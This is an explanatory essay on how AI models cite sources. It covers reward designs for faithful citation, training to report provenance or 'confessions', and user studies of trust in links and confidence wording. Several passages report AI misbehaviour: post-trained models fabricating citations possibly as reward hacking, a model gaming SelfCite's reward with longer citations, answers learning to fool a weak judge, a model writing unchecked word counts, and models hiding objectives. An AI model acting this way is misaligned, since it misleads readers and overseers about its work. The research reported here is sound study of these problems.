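The crudest trick is to add citations. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, penalises "citation stuffing" when there are more than 3.5 citations per source.

Some models may already have learned that more citations look better. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On 900 questions about law, science and medicine, the rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply after post-training but not, overall, before it. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points.

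Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A grader who counts references without opening them would therefore reward fabricated ones.

That doesn't prove such rewards caused it. A third of the questions had no real source to cite, so a model that followed instructions would have had to invent one. Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, but it didn't. To settle the question, someone would have to change the reward during training and compare the results.

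#### Judges that miss things

A judge that checks support can also be too lenient. *DEEPRUBRIC* instructs its judge to rate a statement as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the cited text, so a sentence with the right band, club and city but the wrong year might pass.

Abbas and colleagues tested a small model built to judge whether one text supports another. It did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable, since a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. But in their experiment no passage agreed with the answers from memory, because they had changed the number in every passage. The checker seems to have missed this mismatch, which a better one could catch.

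In ordinary use, though, the real page has the right date and supports claims the model remembered as well as claims it read there. A reward based only on whether the page supports a claim therefore can't teach the model to distinguish between the two.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses a stricter target than support. It gives a 4-billion-parameter model a passage from a scientific paper with a citation missing, and rewards the model only for finding the work the author cited, not another paper that agrees with the passage. The model has to choose from papers it has retrieved, so it can't invent one. This skill is useful for tracing where an idea came from, but it concerns a human author's source, not the model's own.

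### Rewarding real use

The deletion tests described earlier can also serve as a reward. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that answers questions about long documents and cites individual sentences. The reward needs no human labels or separate judge because it uses the probability the model itself gives to each statement.

One part of the reward is *necessity*, which measures how far the statement's log-probability falls when software removes the cited sentences:

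necessity = log p(statement | whole document) − log p(statement | document without the cited text)

The other part is *sufficiency*, which measures how well the log-probability holds when software keeps only the cited sentences:

sufficiency = log p(statement | cited text alone) − log p(statement | whole document)

When they are added, the term for the whole document cancels out:

reward = log p(statement | cited text alone) − log p(statement | everything else)

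Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.8 given the whole document, 0.1 without the cited sentence, and 0.7 given that sentence alone. Necessity is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1) = 2.08 and sufficiency is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8) = −0.13. The reward is their sum, ln(0.7 ÷ 0.1) = 1.95. If the model cited an irrelevant sentence instead, the reward would be negative, because the statement would be improbable given that sentence alone and still probable given the rest of the document.

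Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. They had the model propose up to ten sets of citations for each statement and kept the best one. They also used 2,000 documents with questions to train the model to prefer the better citations.

| Version | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of up to ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training on the preferred citations | 77.9 |
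| Both | 79.1 |

Citation F1 combines citation recall and precision. The training left the accuracy of the answers almost unchanged, at 69.8 compared with 69.6 before.

A model can game this reward too. Citations chosen for a high reward tended to be slightly longer, and a model trained on them learned to make its citations longer instead of better. On one set of questions, precision fell to 63%. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter rejected citations, so that length no longer predicted which citation was better. Precision then rose to 82%.

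The formula can reward redundant citations. If two sentences contain the same fact and the model cites only one, the other still makes the statement probable, so the reward is close to zero. Citing both raises the reward. Citing both may also accurately show what the model relied on, but a reader usually needs only one.

The training rewarded use, but GPT-4o graded the citations on whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The results therefore show that rewarding use improves support, but they don't directly show that the citations became more faithful.

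Abbas and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They calculated necessity and sufficiency for their own models' claims and tested how well each measure distinguished claims that followed the page from those that came from memory. The average AUROC was 0.59 for necessity and 0.67 for sufficiency, where 0.5 is chance. Unlike changing a fact, deleting a passage doesn't force the model to choose between the page and its memory. However, SelfCite has an easier task, because it compares different citations for the same statement and doesn't have to decide which statements came from memory.

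For a remembered statement, the reward barely differs between citing and not citing. If the statement's probability is 0.94 with no text at all and 0.95 with any text that mentions the fact, every reasonable citation scores about 0.01 and citing nothing scores about −0.01, so the reward still slightly favors a citation. A developer could reverse this by subtracting a small amount, say 0.1, for each citation. The model would then learn to leave the citation off the remembered statement and keep it on the one that scored 1.95. The SelfCite format already allows statements without citations, so the change would be simple, but Chuang and colleagues didn't try it.

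### Naming the training document

If a fact came from memory, the model learned it from some training text, so perhaps it could cite that text. In 2024, Khalifa and colleagues proposed *source-aware training*. They attached an identifier to each training document so that the model would associate the document's facts with that identifier, then trained the model to give the identifier along with its answer. They tested this on a small model, using made-up biographies. CitePretrain, from 2025, adds more training, with each fact reworded in several ways. The model learns to recall a document's facts from its identifier and the identifier from a fact.

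A model trained this way could name a particular history of the club as the source of what it learned about the Boardwalk gig, and a reader could look it up. But the model predicts the identifier just as it predicts any other reference, so it can name the wrong document. Software can check that the document exists and contains the fact, but can't easily check that the model learned the fact from it.

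*DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to tag each response with the name of the dataset behind it. With Llama 3 8B, the tags were right 95.9% of the time on average across five datasets. But a separate 1-billion-parameter model, which assigned finished responses to datasets, was right 98.0% of the time. The datasets are different enough to be identified from the response alone, so a high score doesn't show that the tags reflect anything about how the model produced its answers.

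OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, works without special training. It takes an answer from one of the institute's open models and searches the full training data for passages that match parts of the answer word for word. This can show a reader where a phrase appears in the training text.

A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. Thousands of documents may contain "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", and the search will display a few of them. The model might have learned the fact mostly from articles that word it differently, then produced this phrase because it is the most natural wording. To find out whether one document mattered, a developer would have to retrain the model without it. For a well-known fact, the answer would almost certainly stay the same because the other documents would remain.

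Famous facts may have no single source to name, and for obscure ones the model is more likely to name the wrong source. Only a developer with access to the training data can offer citations to it. Saying that an answer is from memory is a weaker claim and much easier to get right.

### Rewarding honest reports

A developer can also ask the model what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a *confession*, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether the answer followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the model's reward.

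In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without reliably counting the words. In its confession, it wrote that the counts were wrong. Those numbers resemble a bad citation because they made the answer look checked when it wasn't.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. This seems to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. For instance, if it broke instructions in 22% of responses, it would have failed to confess a fifth of the violations.

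OpenAI also trained a model with a deliberately weak judge scoring both its main answers and its confessions. The main answers learned to fool the judge, but the confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly every violation. OpenAI thinks this is because a truthful account, backed by evidence, is easier to write than a consistent false one. The experiments were small, and the model had failed to detect most of the violations that its confessions missed.

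*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the honest report from the answer. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to write the report, and switches the adapter off while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter therefore can't make the answers worse. The paper also describes self-report fine-tuning, a 2025 method that taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives, so honesty about one kind of fault may carry over to others.

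Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B confessed to hallucinating citations on 8 of 40 relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to do so. Two Qwen models each confessed on one question. The paper counts these as false confessions. Some may be true, since ordinary models do invent references, but a reader couldn't tell which.

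### Teaching a model to say "from memory"

None of these methods trains a model to label the claims it remembered. How hard that would be depends on what the label reports.

| What the assistant would say | How a developer could check it |
|---|---|
| "I didn't search for this" | Look in the log |
| "I searched, but the pages didn't mention this" | Compare the claim with the pages |
| "The page says this, but I'd have said it anyway" | Change or delete the passage and run the model again |

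An assistant needs no training to report that it didn't search, because the software around it can add that label. To train a model to admit that a claim isn't in the pages, a developer could use something like a confession and reward the model for the admission. OpenAI's results suggest that this might work well, because the evidence is in the model's input.

The last case is much harder. Abbas and colleagues looked for a signal that would let software add such a label automatically. They define provenance honesty as the share of claims that a system presents truthfully as to their origin. A system that cites everything scores 91.8% if 8.2% of its claims came from memory, as with Qwen2.5-7B. A label helps only if it is right often enough:

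share of labels that are right > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

Here c is the harm of missing a remembered claim divided by the harm of labelling a sound citation by mistake. If the two are equally bad, more than half of the labels must be right for labelling to reduce the total harm, and the best detector reached only 45%. If missing a remembered claim is three times as bad, more than 25% must be right. Labelling then reduced the total harm by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by less than 8% for each of the other five models.

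The best signal compared the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages. It mostly revealed what the model knew rather than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the answer without any passages for 220 of its claims, but it followed the altered passage on 191 of those. Once the passages were in the input, the probabilities the model gave to its words no longer showed where a claim had come from. A model asked at that point for the source of a claim may be truly unable to say. Its internal activations might contain more information, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test them.

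Models do better when the page and their memory disagree. In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the altered number and the one from memory and, unprompted, flagged the source as apparently wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. A developer could build on this behavior by training a model on altered passages and rewarding it for reporting both versions and where each came from.

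Such training would need many examples of remembered claims. Otherwise the model could do well by labelling every claim "from the page", which would have been right about 87% of the time for Qwen2.5-14B. The reward for the main answer would also have to stop discouraging the model from labelling claims as remembered. In the example from *DR Tulu*, a remembered claim with an honest label scored 0, while a claim cited to a partly supporting page scored 0.67. Giving such an honestly labelled claim 0.8 would rank it above a weak citation but below a citation to a page that fully supports the claim.

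## How should an answer show where its claims came from?

Even if an assistant knows which of its claims it read, which it remembered and which it worked out, it still has to convey this to someone who may spend ten seconds on the answer. One view is that it should attach visible citations, because people who can see a source are more careful about what they accept. The opposing view is that it should state in plain words where its claims came from and how sure it is, because few people open citations and many trust an answer more just for having them.

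### Do sources make readers more careful?

The best evidence for citations comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a controlled experiment in which Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, without being told that it was wrong half the time. Some answers had an explanation, some had three links, and some had both.

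| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation made people agree more whether or not Theta was right. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a citation is supposed to do. The reduction was ten points for bare answers and six for answers with an explanation, which assistants nearly always give. (People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

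Opening the links seems to have helped. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and about 20% for those who had no sources. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of person who opens links. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened one.

The experiment also gave citations favourable conditions, because all the links were real and relevant, which the audits found was not always true in actual products. Participants still accepted most of the wrong answers. When Theta gave a bare wrong answer, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, although 68% of those final answers were wrong.

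### Trust without checking

One argument against relying on citations is that a link affects even people who never open it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one of the eight AI users interviewed said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". If the assistant remembered the claim and added the link afterwards, that impression is false, and opening the page won't correct it.

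Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether a link has to be relevant to have this effect. They invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some groups got citations to pages that a Google search had found for the finished answer, and others got citations to random pages taken from earlier participants' questions.

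Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the first citation accounted for most of the increase. The paper's abstract states that trust increased even when the citations were random, but the results support this only weakly. In the statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, leaving an increase of about 0.13 on a ten-point scale. The only direct comparison between random citations and none covered answers whose citations people had checked, and it found no reliable difference. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes the effects look more certain than they are.

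People's votes show a similar pattern. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a website where people put a question to two unnamed models that could search, then voted for the answer they preferred. The researchers collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim. They then fitted a model of the form

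P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βx))

where x is how many more citations of a certain kind answer A has, in standardised units, and β measures how strongly such citations go with votes. For supporting citations β was 0.29, and for irrelevant ones it was 0.27. If two answers are otherwise equal, one unit more of either kind corresponds to winning about 57% of votes. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

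This is a correlation, and an answer with many citations may be better in other ways. Many of the irrelevant pages were also close to the subject, so a voter would have had to read carefully to notice the problem. But a model trained on such votes could learn that an irrelevant link is worth almost as much as a good one.

Other research mostly supports the idea that sources raise trust. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that naming sources raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation they tested, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored the sources on subjective questions. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a large experiment in which links raised trust even when they were wrong or invented.

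### How often people open a source

A link's usefulness depends on how many people follow it, and outside experiments very few do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those results pages and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

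The summaries may not have caused the differences between pages with and without them, since Google shows summaries for particular kinds of search. A later analysis of the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), found that the differences remained after allowing for the wording of the query and each person's habits. The 1% may be slightly low, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each summary.

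Chatbot users check references more often, but still not much. In a user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants checked references most often when using ChatGPT. They were satisfied with most of the chatbots tested, including some with less accurate references.

| Setting | How often people checked a source |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta | Opened one in 26% of tasks that had sources |
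| ChatGPT in the 2026 user study | Opened about 12%, hovered over about 22% |
| Ding and colleagues' experiment | Hovered over a citation for 10% of answers |
| Google's AI summaries | Opened one on 1% of visits |

These rates could explain why sources help in one setting and might do harm in another. Suppose 80% of readers would accept a wrong claim that has no link. With a link, a share k of readers open the page and notice the mistake, and the rest become 5 points more likely to accept the claim. The share who accept it is then

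(1 − k) × 0.85

People opened a source about 28% of the time when Theta gave a bare wrong answer. If k is 28%, 61% of people accept the claim, so the link helps a lot. If k is 1%, 84% accept it, and the link does slightly more harm than good. The link breaks even when k is about 6%.

The 5 points are invented, and the true figure may be smaller. In the experiment with Theta, people who ignored the sources did no worse than people who had none. The 1% is also an average over every kind of search, including many where a mistake would hardly matter. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, 39% said they double-checked answers partly because the subject was important or high-stakes. People tend to overstate how much they check, but they probably use a link beside a drug dose more often than one beside a film's release date.

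### Saying how sure it is

A statement of doubt has an advantage over a link because it can influence readers who never click. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. All of these answers included links, and half were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the phrasing was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

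First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure," lowered people's agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal wording had smaller effects that could have been chance. People who saw the impersonal wording more often blamed the difficulty of the question or conflicting information, while those who saw the first-person wording more often blamed the AI.

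The researchers placed the doubtful phrases at random, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They still helped, because they raised accuracy on wrong answers more than they lowered it on right ones. In the first-person group, accuracy rose from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and fell from 92% to 89% when it was right. The phrases should help more if an assistant uses them mainly when its answers are wrong.

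The experiment also counts against relying on links alone. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people got 33% of the questions right, even though every answer had links. People without the AI, nearly all of whom searched the web themselves, got 65% of the same questions right. However, people who saw "I'm not sure" were less keen to use the system again, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave out the doubt.

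Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" seem too close in meaning to explain a 32-point gap. Every percentage is a multiple of four, so each phrase may have had only about 25 ratings, and some of the gap could be noise. But an assistant that chooses freely among such phrases will probably influence readers in ways unrelated to its confidence.

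Confidence labels and percentages also have problems. In Warren and colleagues' main experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, and the wrong dose was five times too high. Some screenshots had a confidence label or percentage, some had source icons, and some had neither.

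People rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the ratings were 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. The indicator was arbitrary, yet it affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, it no longer mattered whether the indicator was high or low. Participants saw screenshots and couldn't open any sources, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether links help people catch mistakes.

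The interviews suggest one reason confidence labels have so little effect. Some people took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

Giving a reason for the doubt, such as the *Model Spec*'s "If my information is up to date", avoids much of this confusion. The label "from memory" also gives a reason, but none of these experiments tested it. It might prompt readers to check the claim, as "I'm not sure" did, or they might take it as an admission that the assistant made the claim up.

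### One answer, five disclosures

To compare the options, suppose someone asks how many people live in Paraguay. The assistant remembers the census figure, finds a newer estimate on Worldometer and works out why they differ:

> Paraguay's 2022 census counted about 6.1 million people. One estimate for January 2025 is about 7.0 million. Most of the gap probably comes from different methods, not growth.

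The answer has 28 words and doesn't disclose where any of it came from. Here are five ways to add that.

| Disclosure | What the reader learns | How it can mislead | Added length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of links at the end | A page exists that bears on the answer | Worldometer seems to cover all three sentences | 2 words |
| A link for each claim | Which page to open for which claim | A page found afterwards looks like the origin | 3 small markers |
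| A quotation for each claim | The exact words behind the claim | A true quotation can be selective or beside the point | About 15 words each |
| A label for each claim | Which claims the assistant recalled, read or inferred | The label may be wrong, and a reader may confuse origin with reliability | 7 words |
| One sentence for the whole answer | The mix of recall, reading and inference | Vague wording can hide the mix | 14 words |

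A list of sources at the end, such as "Source: Worldometer", is the weakest of these. If a reader opens the page to check the census figure and can't find it, they can't tell whether the assistant made a mistake or never meant to cite the page for that figure.

Suppose an answer gives a figure from memory, a newer estimate from a search, and an inference, each in its own sentence. A link shows where the newer estimate came from, but the other two sentences are harder to handle. If the product requires a link for every claim, the assistant has to find a page for a figure it already remembered, and may attach a loosely related page to the inference. If it links only the estimate, the reader can't tell whether the other sentences came from memory or the assistant forgot to cite them.

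A quotation saves the reader a click, and Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked seeing exactly which words an answer relied on. Here it would also show that the assistant had rounded Worldometer's figure. But the inference may not appear on any page, so there may be nothing to quote for it. Exact words can also support a false answer, as GopherCite's quotation about Red Bull and wings showed. Quotations for two of the three sentences would be longer than the answer itself.

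Labels such as "from memory", "from this page" and "my inference" are the only option here that shows which of the three origins each claim has, and readers can see them without clicking. But the assistant has to label claims correctly, and it is doubtful that it can do so for "from this page", because Abbas and colleagues found no reliable way to detect whether a model had used a page or its memory. Readers may also treat the labels as a ranking of reliability. In this answer, the remembered figure is a count that is unlikely to change much and the figure from the web is an estimate, so a reader who distrusted anything "from memory" would discount the wrong number.

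One sentence can convey the same information as the labels: "I looked up the 2025 estimate, recalled the census figure and inferred the explanation." That is twice as long as the labels here, but a sentence can be shorter when an answer has many claims. For a dozen claims, "I looked up the prices and wrote the rest from memory" takes 11 words, while a dozen labels would take at least 24. This works well only when the claims divide neatly by source. The assistant should avoid saying "I searched the web for this," which is true of the answer as a whole but implies that every claim came from the search, when only the 2025 estimate did.

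An assistant can also put the origin into the sentences themselves:

> I recall that Paraguay's 2022 census counted about 6.1 million people. Worldometer's estimate for January 2025 is about 7.0 million. I'm guessing that most of the gap comes from different methods, not growth.

This adds only five words. "Worldometer" can be the link, and readers who don't open it still learn whose estimate it is. "My guess" marks the last sentence as an uncertain inference. For short answers, this approach seems better than any of the five, though it would get tiresome over several paragraphs.

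### What if readers ignore the labels?

One objection to labeling every claim is that people will stop noticing the labels. They already ignore most links, and a page where every sentence begins with "from memory" would be irritating.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks an AI's answer into separate claims, matches each with evidence from scientific papers, and flags unsupported claims and points the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited AI-written text, once with this tool and once with ordinary citations. Their trust in the AI was lower with the tool (3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 with ordinary citations), but they kept about as much of the AI's text. They also rated the tool harder to use.

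So detailed disclosure made experts more suspicious but didn't lead them to act on it. This may be because they had only about 20 minutes per task and were new to the tool. The measure of reliance is also crude, since it would count someone who carefully checked a sentence and left it unchanged as relying on the AI. But most people who ask an assistant questions have less time and expertise than these researchers, so the problem is likely to be worse for them.

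The usual reply is that only claims that would change a decision need a label. A developer could have the assistant check whether the user would act differently if a given claim were false. For example, someone writing a quiz about the 2022 census needs only the first figure for Paraguay. But a person ordering a vaccine dose for every resident needs to know that the two figures differ by 900,000 and that the explanation for the gap is a guess, because the guess affects how many doses to buy.

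This fits Warren and colleagues' survey, in which 79% of respondents thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, and 77% thought so for legal matters. The figure was 59% for everyday information such as recipes and trips, and 42% for games and entertainment.

The assistant often won't know what decision the user is making, though. The quiz writer and the vaccine buyer might ask about Paraguay's population in the same words. When the purpose is unclear, the assistant can go by the subject, labelling the sources of claims about doses and deadlines by default, and it can give more detail when the user explains what the answer is for. It should also label a claim, even if little depends on it, whenever the user would otherwise assume the wrong source, such as when a search they asked for has failed.

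If an assistant labels only some claims, readers may assume it has checked the others. A product can reduce this risk by giving unlabelled text a fixed meaning, for instance that it comes from memory or ordinary reasoning, and explaining this where users will see it. It can also keep a fuller record of the pages opened and the passages used behind a button under the answer, which most people will never press but someone like the vaccine buyer might.
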